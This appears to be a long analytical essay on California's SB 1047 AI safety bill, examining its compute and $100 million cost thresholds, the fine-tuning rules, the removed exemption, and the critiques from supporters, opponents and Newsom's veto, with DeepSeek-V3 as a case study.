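The earlier phrase, "at the time of training", was ambiguous because cloud prices may change during a long run. It could also have described either the prices or the developer's assessment of them. Suppose a run of just over 10^26 operations takes 70 million GPU-hours, and the price falls from $2 an hour at the start to $1.30 at the end. The computing power is worth $140 million at the first price and $91 million at the second. Under the 5 June wording, the developer could have argued for the lower figure, but the new wording required the higher one.

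The change also suited the bill's first duties, which applied before training began, when a developer could not yet know a later price.

Orrick quotes the new wording in a client note dated 19 July, so the amendments of 3 July had left it alone.

The June amendments also replaced the 25% rule with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, which stayed in the final bill. A fine-tuned model no longer had to reach 10^26 operations separately, as it did under the 5 June version.

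For the smallest covered models, the two rules gave similar results. They diverged as the original model grew:

| Compute used to train the original | 25 per cent of it | Fixed figure |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

On the H100 assumptions at $2 an hour, a company fine-tuning the largest of these models could have used almost $350 million of computing power under the 25% rule before taking over responsibility for the model. The fixed figure lowered that to about $42 million. The change therefore benefited the original developers of very large models, including open-source ones, and disadvantaged companies that did a great deal of further training.

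The fixed figure was also easier to use. To apply the 25% rule, a company had to know how much compute the original developer had used, which developers do not always publish. With a fixed figure, the company could check its own records, although it still had to know whether the original was a covered model.

The committee's amendments removed the limited duty exemption. They also let a state office revise the two compute figures starting in 2027, but not the $100 million threshold.

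### The $10 million floor in August

The fine-tuning test still had no cost condition. Wiener announced one on 15 August, in a package of amendments that also abolished the proposed Frontier Model Division. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* said the bill's text would follow "in the coming days", and the next version is dated 19 August. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so his overview gives the supporters' account of the changes.

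He described the new condition as a permanent threshold to protect the open-source ecosystem. It would have made little immediate difference, because 3 × 10^25 operations already cost far more than $10 million at $2 per H100-hour. Its main value to small developers was that an agency could lower the compute figure but could not change the cost condition.

The amendments also dealt with fine-tuning by more than one company. A company that downloaded an open-source model might not have known how much fine-tuning was done before release, and might have worried that adding a little more would take the total over the limit. Calvin wrote that a company would have obligations only if it did the full threshold amount of fine-tuning itself. He expected ordinary common-law principles to stop companies from splitting a large job to avoid the rule.

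The definition of a developer changed to match. In June it referred to fine-tuning with "a sufficient quantity of computing power". In LegiPlex's copy of the 22 August version, it refers to a quantity of "computing power and cost" above the amounts in the definition of a covered model.

That version also has the $10 million phrase in the definition of a derivative, where it has the wrong effect, and an inflation clause that still refers to a single "dollar amount". Both problems remained in the text that the Assembly and Senate approved on 28 and 29 August.

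## The case for the cost floor as protection for smaller developers

Supporters of SB 1047 defended the $100 million cost floor as a guarantee that small developers would have no obligations under the bill. Wiener had stated a similar aim before the floor was added. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), published ten days before the May town hall, he wrote that he wanted safety requirements only for "large and well-resourced developers". He acknowledged good-faith concerns that the wording could burden smaller developers and academics, and said he was looking for changes that would give them clarity.

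In that letter, Wiener described the models his bill targeted as costing more than $100 million to train "today". The June amendment turned that estimate into a legal condition, so the bill would not reach cheaper models if the price of compute fell.

### How the argument works

On the H100 assumptions used earlier, 10^26 operations cost $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour. If an operation became ten times cheaper, the same run would cost $14 million, which many startups could raise. If it became a hundred times cheaper, the run would cost $1.4 million, which some university laboratories could afford. A law with only an operations threshold would then apply to developers it was never meant to regulate.

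Opponents made much the same point. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) compared the bill's thresholds to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" less powerful than today's smartphones. This is a good argument against a fixed operations threshold, but it is weaker against the June version of SB 1047 because $100 million buys more operations as compute gets cheaper.

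Supporters also argued that the companies above the floor could cope with the duties. Some compliance costs, such as writing a safety protocol, depend little on the size of the model. A hypothetical $2 million in such costs would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but 40 per cent to that of a $5 million one. Wiener gave no estimate of compliance costs in his letter of 1 July 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, and Andreessen Horowitz gave none in its reply.

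Wiener wrote instead that the large labs had already publicly committed to the safety testing his bill would require. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. It said the bill would not create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models". Ari Kagan, speaking for one of the sponsors at the town hall that Transformer reported on, said a developer's precautions would be proportional to the risks it found.

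A dollar figure is also easy to check against a budget. A company with $20 million that rents its chips at market rates can tell without legal advice that it cannot train a $100 million model. This answers one of Andreessen Horowitz's complaints, that every developer would have to build in a shutdown capability because nobody could know before training whether a model was covered. Only developers planning a run near the threshold would have that problem.

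The cost floor is less reliable protection for a company that pays well below the market rate, because the bill calculated training costs using average cloud prices. Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that a developer "must spend at least $100 million" on training before it faced any obligations, apart from those for heavy fine-tuning. A startup with a large discount or donated computing time could have faced obligations after spending much less.

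### Why supporters kept the compute threshold

The bill could have spared small companies with the $100 million condition alone. In his July letter, Wiener gave two reasons for also keeping the threshold of 10^26 operations. It excluded the models already on the market, which developers had tested for highly hazardous capabilities, and it matched the federal executive order. He described the cost floor as a further condition to keep the bill focused on "only the largest and most powerful models".

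A threshold based only on cost could have covered models that Wiener wanted to leave out. At $4 per H100-hour, $100 million buys about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, according to Understanding AI's July 2024 article *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. At that price, a cost-only threshold would have covered a model trained with that much compute, even though that is less than half of the federal threshold. Requiring both conditions excludes such a model at any price.

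The protection for small developers also depended on the bill covering only models that met both conditions. In August, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024) described the bill as applying to systems that cost more than $100 million "or" exceeded a certain amount of computing power. If either condition had been enough, the cost floor would not have protected a small developer whose model crossed the compute threshold.

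### Large training runs and large companies

The cost floor applies to the training of a single model, so it separates small companies from large ones only roughly. For example, a startup with 50 employees and $2 billion in funding would take on every duty in the bill if it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which would use $278 million of computing power at $2 per H100-hour. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue could use about $690 million of computing power to train ten separate models with 5 × 10^25 operations each, and none would be a covered model.

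Wiener defended the bill as targeting large models. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Representative Zoe Lofgren, he wrote that the largest systems had "the greatest potential for both benefit and harm". If he was right, the bill should cover a rich startup's large model and leave out smaller models. But protection for small companies is then a side effect that lasts only as long as they train small models. A revenue test would protect them more directly, and Wiener's later bill, SB 53, focused on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to TechCrunch (2025).

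Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", claiming that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above it and that several of its portfolio companies had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But that money may pay for many training runs, and each model would also have had to exceed 10^26 operations. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had done so.

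The firm's evidence that the bill would soon cover many more models was also weak. The firm listed three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. It then predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But the bill applied the 3 × 10^25 figure only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. None of the three models would have been covered, and none came from a small company.

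The growth rate cited in the letter does support a narrower objection, that a startup trying to match the leading labs would have to exceed both thresholds. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would be followed a year later by one trained with about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which would cost over $200 million at $2 per H100-hour. Wiener's claim in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* that his bill "doesn't cover startups" was therefore too broad. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the bill's campaign website, claimed only that "the vast majority" of startups would be exempt.

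A startup near the frontier would also face an abrupt change at $100 million, since training compute valued at $99 million would bring no duties and $101 million could bring all of them. Andreessen Horowitz argued that large software companies had "armies of lawyers" to handle such duties, while startups would need expensive outside counsel. That is a fair point about the few startups in this position, which might lack the safety teams and procedures that the Assembly committee had in mind, but it does not apply to the many more that would never train a model that large.

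Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds and advises early-stage startups, presented themselves as defenders of "the little guy" against the market leaders. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out that both owned stakes in OpenAI and that all the major AI companies either lobbied against the bill or belonged to groups that did. Their opposition makes it unlikely that the market leaders devised the bill to shut out competitors, though a rule can burden newcomers even when established companies dislike it.

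### Objections that remained after June

Opposition continued after Wiener added the cost floor. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that AI entrepreneurs were stepping up their campaign. More than 140 companies signed a letter from Y Combinator, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

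Y Combinator claimed that courts could apply the bill to "pedestrian software" and that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that the two thresholds excluded ordinary software and that perjury required a deliberate lie. Andreessen Horowitz made the complaint about criminal penalties more carefully, arguing that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk and that lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of. The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury, and Calvin said this left no new criminal liability in the bill.

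Some opponents were still arguing against older versions of the bill. On 6 August, the venture capital association NVCA wrote to the Assembly that compliance would have "an outsized impact" on small teams. Its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) does not mention the cost floor, and it quotes a rule about hazardous capabilities that Wiener had removed in June.

#### Companies that build on covered models

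A startup that never trains a large model may still depend on one, but under the June text, it would not have counted as a developer if it only connected a covered model to its own software. The text therefore does not support Andreessen Horowitz's claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The firm based this claim on the lack of a minimum cost or compute in the definition of a derivative.

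The firm was right that fine-tuning had no cost floor at the time, though Wiener announced one two weeks later.

It also argued that the shutdown requirement applied to every covered model, even one outside the developer's control, because only derivatives had an exception. But the June text counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the exception applied to copies that startups had downloaded.

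Startups that used a covered model through its developer's service were more exposed. Andreessen Horowitz warned that they could suddenly lose access if the Attorney General obtained an order to shut the model down. The August amendments removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion as remedies, but a court could still have issued an injunction. The cost floor would not have helped these startups because it only determined which developers owed duties.

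#### Open models

The most serious objection was that companies such as Meta might stop releasing the weights of their largest models. In a June letter to Wiener, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and would discourage an important way for startups to compete. Wiener answered that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-source releases. Even if he was right on both points, a startup exempt from the bill could lose a free model that it could not afford to replace.

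Understanding AI explains why Meta might decide not to release a model. Meta trains its models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards by fine-tuning. The July version of the bill would have required Meta to provide reasonable assurance about these modified versions as well as the original. Meta's lawyers might decide that the company could comply safely only by withholding the weights. It was also unclear whether Meta could defend a release by pointing to its benefits, such as helping security teams find weaknesses in their own systems.

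Some supporters accepted that the bill might stop a release. Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if it did, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". This argument is persuasive if the model could help someone kill thousands of people, but less so if the developer holds back a fairly safe model because its lawyers are cautious, as startups feared.

The sponsors argued that developers should bear some of this responsibility. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told The Markup that the bill held technology companies to the same standards as makers of most other American products. Wiener added that people could already sue the developer of a model of any size if the model harmed them. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users often prevented negligence claims for purely economic losses. This reply does little to answer Wiener's point about catastrophic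 harm, where many victims would be dead or injured and have no contract with the developer.

The August amendments reduced the risk to open developers by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Calvin explained that a developer would be responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. If an attacker could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the original developer would not be liable. But Meta would still have had to take reasonable care over what others might do with a covered model, so it could have had reason to withhold one.

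The cost floor helped users of open models only by exempting more of those models from the bill. At $1 per H100-hour, Meta could have trained and released a model with almost four times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B without having any duties under the bill.

The open-source groups Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener on 8 August that they supported the bill's goals but still saw "significant room" to improve it so that it would not harm their community. The bill was then amended, but an *Open Letter* with 228 signatories, including the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, asked for a veto and warned that the bill would stifle open-source development and discourage small businesses.

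## The case that the cost floor weakened the bill

The June amendments dismayed some supporters of regulating large AI models in California. According to MultiState, they argued that limiting the bill to the largest and best-financed models would shorten its useful life. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended the bill through the spring, made this argument in the most detail and wrote that the new definition left the bill "severely weakened".

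Mowshowitz objected to the change from "or" to "and". A model could meet the Senate's definition through either its compute or its expected performance, but the June definition set minimums for both compute and cost. He argued that the old definition would have grown stronger over time as training methods improved, while the new one would grow weaker as compute got cheaper.

He thought that 10^26 operations would probably cost less than $100 million before the end of 2024, and that the compute threshold would then stop mattering. Better methods would worsen the problem by making models below the cost floor more capable.

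The "or" linked compute to performance and the "and" linked it to cost, however, so the effects of the two changes need separating.

### How the similar-performance clause would have worked

In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, the blogger Scott Alexander described the performance test as covering models that used new techniques to match a larger model with less compute. Before training such a model, a developer had to compare its expected scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) with those that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 could achieve.

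The California Legislature's April text referred to benchmarks "commonly used to quantify the general performance of state-of-the-art foundation models" but did not name any. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz read this as calling for an overall judgement, so a model would not be covered just because it did well on a single benchmark. He thought this was a sensible rule.

The comparison with 2024 was less clear. If a company had used more than 10^26 operations that year to train a model no better than OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5, then on a literal reading, any model that matched it might be covered. Mowshowitz thought the drafters clearly meant the performance that a state-of-the-art training run could achieve, whether or not anyone carried one out. He still recommended stating this in the bill and specifying a date in 2024.

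The developer would have made the first assessment, and a court might have had to decide whether it was reasonable. The early June version of the bill required the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office for AI models, to issue guidance by July 2026 on how to determine whether a model was covered. By June, Wiener had already deleted the performance test, which was the part that most needed explaining.

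Critics also objected to how broadly the clause would apply. The policy writer Dean Ball, in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, pointed out that open models as good as GPT-3.5 were already common, and he expected them to catch up with GPT-4 too. Mowshowitz had named Meta and Mistral as companies that might have to comply one day. Ball replied that Mistral was a French startup less than a year old, almost certainly with fewer than 50 employees. He also found the February wording ambiguous, because a model with the same "general capability" could be a general-purpose model or one generally able to do a particular task.

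Another critic, Neil Chilson, called the clause anti-competitive because a company that built a small, efficient model would face the same compliance costs as its larger rivals. Mowshowitz answered that the bill used 10^26 operations only to estimate which models would have advanced capabilities, so an equally capable model should have the same duties however little compute it took. His answer is persuasive if general benchmark scores are a good guide to dangerous abilities.

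Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who supported the bill, also wanted the clause removed. In *Thoughts on SB 1047*, he wrote that developers could probably raise their scores on most benchmarks without making their models much more capable. He also wanted to avoid disputes over which models were covered. A threshold of 10^26 operations alone would be simpler and would ensure that covered models were expensive to train.

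### The limited duty exemption

A definition that covered cheaper models every year would eventually have included many harmless ones. The limited duty exemption addressed this by freeing a developer from most duties if its model had no hazardous capabilities. A capability was hazardous if it could help someone cause a critical harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. It counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

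A developer could claim the exemption before training if it expected its model to be weaker than an existing safe one. The new model had to score lower on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general capability. The existing model had to be exempt already, or fall outside the definition of a covered model and "manifestly" lack hazardous capabilities. A developer that could not make this comparison had to train its model with all the required safeguards. It could then claim the exemption if it tested the finished model and found no hazardous capabilities.

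Suppose one company trains the most capable model of its day, finds nothing hazardous in it and claims an exemption. A second company planning a weaker model can claim an exemption before training by citing the first model. If the first company's tests had shown that its model could help make a biological weapon, the second company could not have relied on that model.

Greenblatt expected only about three organisations to be close enough to the frontier to need the longer procedure. He also thought the next generation of models, such as GPT-5, would probably lack hazardous capabilities, which would have made exemptions common. Mowshowitz thought the exemption did "an excellent job" of dealing with models that the definition covered unnecessarily.

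A developer claiming an exemption had to explain the basis for it to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake before training could correct it by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing the run and shutting the model down until the developer complied. A developer could not rely on an exemption if it had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk, such as one the developer of a comparable model had already identified.

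Greenblatt thought the exemption's requirement to score lower on "all benchmarks" was too strict, because individual scores can be noisy. The 5 June amendments also left a gap in the rules for claiming the exemption before training. Those rules referred to the benchmarks in the definition of a covered model, but Wiener had deleted the benchmarks from that definition along with the similar-performance clause.

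It was also unclear how long developers could honestly keep claiming exemptions. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz quotes Jessica Taylor, who noted that developers did not know how to prevent jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Mowshowitz agreed and said developers should judge a model as though users would succeed in jailbreaking it. He believed the public models of spring 2024 would still qualify for an exemption, but that at some point new models would not.

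### Why the committee removed it

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to decide whether a model qualified for an exemption before training it. It argued that they needed the exemption to train the model but could get it only by training and testing the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes the Chamber's conclusion that this "perpetual catch-22" would prevent companies from training frontier models.

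The Chamber was wrong about that, because a developer could train a model without an exemption if it followed the safeguards. The 16 April amendments had made this clearer by changing "shall determine" to "may determine", so a developer did not have to consider an exemption before training.

The objection was stronger for developers at the frontier. They could not cite a safe, more capable model, so they had to pay for the full safeguards even if their own model later proved harmless. They also had to refrain from training if there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, which is hard to judge before the model exists.

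The committee removed the exemption in the amendments it considered on 18 June, about two weeks after Wiener added the cost floor. It agreed that asking developers to assess a model before training was confusing. It also reasoned that the bill treated advanced models above a certain amount of compute as inherently risky, so it made "little sense" to exempt some of them completely.

These reasons do not fully justify the decision. The first applies only to exemptions claimed before training, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also removed exemptions based on tests of a finished model. The second is hard to reconcile with the committee's own view that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless. The committee could have put more emphasis on another problem, which it mentioned only in passing. Developers certified their own models and could then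 drop most of the safeguards.

Greenblatt regretted the removal. He thought it would make compliance "notably more expensive" without improving safety, especially for companies behind the frontier that could have claimed an exemption before training. These companies could still argue in their risk assessments that a model was too weak to be dangerous, but that would take more work. He became less certain that the bill was good, though he still thought it would probably do more good than harm.

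### How much the bill lost

Mowshowitz acknowledged that the cost floor might make little practical difference. He expected the largest models to use far more compute than $100 million could buy, so their developers would still have duties under the bill. He thought a company that spent $100 million on training in 2026 would be behind those developers and could have claimed an exemption anyway, so the cost floor would save it only a little paperwork.

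He wrote this before the committee abolished the exemption. After that, a company behind the frontier had either all the duties of a covered developer or none, depending on whether its model met the definition. The cost floor could therefore exempt the company from much more than paperwork, and the public would lose more protection if the company's model was dangerous.

Mowshowitz's reasoning also works only while the larger models are safe. Suppose a leading company finds that a model trained with $500 million of computing power can help make a biological weapon, and puts strict safeguards on it. Three years later, another company matches that model using $80 million of computing power. The Senate's text would have covered the second model, and its developer could not properly have claimed an exemption. Under the June definition, the developer would have had no duties. The Legislature would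 have had three years to prepare, but it would have needed to pass another law.

The cost floor is only partly responsible for this gap. Suppose training methods improve until each operation achieves as much as four did in 2024, and the price of an H100 falls to 72 cents an hour. On the earlier assumptions, $100 million would then buy 2 × 10^26 operations. The table shows the largest model that each definition would leave out.

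| Definition | Operations used | Operations needed for the same performance in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Just under 2.5 × 10^25 | Just under 10^26 |
| More than 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |

In this example, removing the performance test raises the limit fourfold, and adding the cost floor then doubles it. At any price above $1.44 an hour, the cost floor would not raise the limit further.

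How much the cost floor weakened the bill therefore depends on the price of compute, which was uncertain even in 2024. Mowshowitz's Asterisk article, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, put the cost of 10^26 operations at between tens and hundreds of millions of dollars, a range that spans the $100 million floor. How much removing the performance test weakened the bill depends on progress in training methods. Greenblatt believed that methods were improving considerably faster than compute was getting cheaper. If he was right, most of the weakening that Mowshowitz described came from deleting the performance test, and removing the cost floor would not have restored it.

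Greenblatt recommended using the compute threshold alone. He recognised that models trained with 10^25 operations might become hazardous as methods improved, but thought this risk was a reasonable trade-off for a simpler rule.

Mowshowitz still supported the bill in August, although by then he was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. In his guide to the amended text, he called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He thought its main contribution was transparency, because the developers of the largest models would have to publish their safety protocols and test results. The cost floor would not exempt those developers from this as long as they kept spending well over $100 million on compute to train a model.

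## The case that neither compute nor cost identifies dangerous models

Mowshowitz and Greenblatt disputed Wiener's definition, but all three treated training compute as a rough sign of danger. Other critics argued that a model's danger depends on what it can do and how people use it, and that the number of training operations and their cost are poor guides to both. Governor Newsom made this the main argument of his veto message.

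### The veto message

Newsom (2024) told the Senate that the key question was whether to regulate a model by the cost and number of its computations, or to evaluate "the system's actual risks" regardless of those figures. He wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, or more so.

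He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A large system would face strict standards even when it performed "the most basic functions".

The Legislature should cover more models if small ones can be as dangerous as large ones, but if the danger comes from how AI is used, it should regulate the hospitals, employers and utilities that use it and worry less about a large model that drafts emails. Newsom did not propose a definition of either kind. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

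The complaint about use fits poorly with the harms in SB 1047. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot at home, and a rule for hospitals or banks would not affect that person. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers may build such systems unsafely, the state has no way to enforce limits on what users then do with them. His argument goes too far for hospitals, which regulators can inspect, but it is right about an anonymous user with a downloaded model.

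Newsom's complaint is stronger for harms such as bias in a hiring tool, which depend heavily on where the tool is used. SB 1047 did not cover these harms, and Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen other bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law Is Bad for Everyone* that regulation should target applications rather than technology. He gave healthcare as an example of a field with risky applications. He mainly objected that a developer might be liable if someone used its model to cause $500 million in damage, which he thought no developer could guarantee to prevent. The "hazardous capability" clause he was writing about is not in the final text, which required reasonable care instead of a guarantee.

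The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, another prominent opponent, argued in Fortune on 6 August that the bill would damage the American AI ecosystem despite its good intentions (Li, 2024). In September Newsom asked her and two other academics to lead a study of AI policy for the state. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses thresholds and takes a position between those of the bill's critics and defenders.

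### Hooker's critique of compute thresholds

Machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker published the most detailed technical criticism, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), while the bill was before the Assembly. She concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She wrote mainly about the EU's AI Act and the executive order by President Biden that was the source of SB 1047's 10^26 figure.

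To choose a compute threshold on scientific grounds, lawmakers need to know roughly how much compute produces a dangerous ability. Scaling laws are formulas that relate compute to a model's error in predicting text, and Hooker pointed out that they have proved reliable only for that error. Skill at writing code has risen fairly predictably with compute, but other abilities rise erratically or seem to appear suddenly. Researchers also often fit the formulas to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires a training run. Hooker found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over some other number.

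Hooker's argument is a stronger objection to the 10^26 figure than to the bill itself. If nobody can predict which abilities the next model will have, that is a good reason to test it, as Wiener had said. But it doesn't determine which models to test, and Hooker thought a fixed compute threshold would increasingly cover the wrong ones.

Critics of compute thresholds often fail to distinguish three claims: that small or specialised models can be dangerous, that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and that improvements made after training are not counted. The evidence for these claims differs considerably.

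### Small and specialised models

Hooker gave several examples of small models that outperform much larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily beat Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years.

These comparisons are based on parameters, while SB 1047's threshold was based on operations. By the rule of thumb, an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much training compute as a 180-billion-parameter one if it is trained on 22.5 times as many tokens. Some of the improvement on the leaderboard may therefore have come from longer training, which counts toward a compute threshold. A good general score is also weak evidence that a model could help cause mass casualties. Hooker cited research linking larger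 models to toxic text and leaks of private data at levels of compute far below 10^25, but neither was a critical harm under the bill.

The claim about specialised models has better support. According to Hooker, the biological model xTrimoPGLM used about six times the federal order's lower threshold for such models, 10^23 operations. Its training compute was still less than 1 per cent of SB 1047's threshold, so the bill would not have covered even a much larger model of this type.

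However, Hooker also wrote that the biological models near or above the federal threshold did not seem to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier ones. These models are evidence that SB 1047 could have missed a dangerous biological model, but not that one existed. Newsom gave no example either, and claimed only that such models "may emerge".

A lower threshold for biological models would have closed part of this gap, but Hooker argued that a developer could easily avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training data, so that the model did not count as biological. She named two models, Galactica-120B and a version of Llama adapted for proteins, that have biological abilities although their developers did not train them mainly on biological sequences.

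### Better methods and DeepSeek-V3

The clearest example of better methods appeared in December 2024, about three months after the veto. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, reported that it had trained a model called DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. This is a mixture-of-experts design, in which different groups of parameters, the "experts", handle different tokens. The rule of thumb counts the parameters in use:

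6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that time would cost $5.576 million.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | SB 1047 | Model's share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 3.3 × 10^24 operations | More than 10^26 | About one-thirtieth |
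| Value of computing power | $5.576 million | More than $100 million | About one-eighteenth |

The model would not have reached either threshold under any reasonable method of counting. Hooker noted that existing policies did not explain how to count operations in a mixture-of-experts model, and she recommended including all the experts. Treating all 671 billion parameters as active for every token overstates the operations, but still gives only about 6 × 10^25. The compute would have cost $100 million only if the price were about $36 per GPU-hour.

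DeepSeek spent much more than $5.6 million to develop the model, because that figure excludes earlier research and experiments. SB 1047 appears to have excluded these costs too, so a developer would have compared a similar figure with the $100 million threshold.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) acknowledges that some people have questioned DeepSeek's numbers, but the numbers are at least consistent with one another. The main training stage took 2.664 million GPU-hours, so each chip would have performed about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is about 35 per cent of an H100's 16-bit peak, slightly below the range Meta reported for Llama 3. This check relies on DeepSeek's own token count, but the company would have had to train on about 450 trillion tokens, rather than the 14.8 trillion it reported, to cross 10^26 operations.

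In DeepSeek's own tests, its model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of the time, though it did worse on factual questions in English. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, which did no better despite using 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many, on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's model needed fewer partly because of its mixture-of-experts design, its use of 8-bit arithmetic, and a more compact way of keeping earlier text in memory.

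An elevenfold difference is large enough to matter for a fixed threshold, although one pair of models cannot establish how fast methods are improving, and Meta may simply have chosen an expensive design. By March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed another DeepSeek model, R1, as a frontier model alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They warned that compute thresholds might need very frequent updates because methods were improving quickly.

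Wiener had deliberately set SB 1047's threshold above the models already on the market, so DeepSeek-V3 falling below it did not mean the bill had failed by its own standard. DeepSeek's benchmarks also measured knowledge, mathematics and programming, so they did not show that the model could cause a critical harm.

If matching a dangerous model took a tenth of the compute one generation later, a second developer could match one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations by using only 2 × 10^25. Because Wiener had deleted the similar-performance clause, the bill would impose no duties on that developer.

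### Improvements after training

A finished model can become more useful without further training. Its developer or users can have it write out intermediate steps before answering, or generate many answers and select the best. They can also connect it to a search engine or other software. These methods use compute when the model runs, but they don't add to its training compute.

Hooker cited estimates that some of these techniques, together with other improvements after the main training run, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could perform like an unimproved one trained with 10^26. The estimates are from 2023 and cover only some techniques, so they give only a rough sense of scale. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers were increasingly shifting compute from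 training models to running them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the same objection to compute thresholds, but it relies on earlier papers, including Hooker's, and adds no new measurements.

Counting every later round of training in the total would not solve the problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute as the main training run. For DeepSeek-V3, the final round took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, or less than 0.2 per cent. In that round DeepSeek used distillation to transfer reasoning skills from one of its R1 models, and it reported a notable improvement. DeepSeek's cost table for V3 has no entry for training R1.

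SB 1047 did not settle how to count compute for distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers. The bill counted the computing power that a model was "trained using", and a court would have had to decide whether this included the compute behind those answers. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only the main training run, partly because many companies may fine-tune the same model and each would otherwise have to recalculate the total.

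These improvements weaken the threshold less if every developer can use them. If they make all models perform as though they had ten times the training compute, the models trained with the most compute should still be the most capable. The threshold would then be a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous, but could still be used to choose which models to test first. It would be less useful for that if some developers spent far more than others on running their models.

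SB 1047 did address later improvements to models it already covered. The definition of "post-training modification" in the California State Assembly analysis of the June text includes giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards or combining it with other software. The final bill still required developers of covered models to consider later modifications in their tests. But a model below the threshold could gain just as much from the same techniques without bringing its developer under the bill.

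### Compute as a first filter

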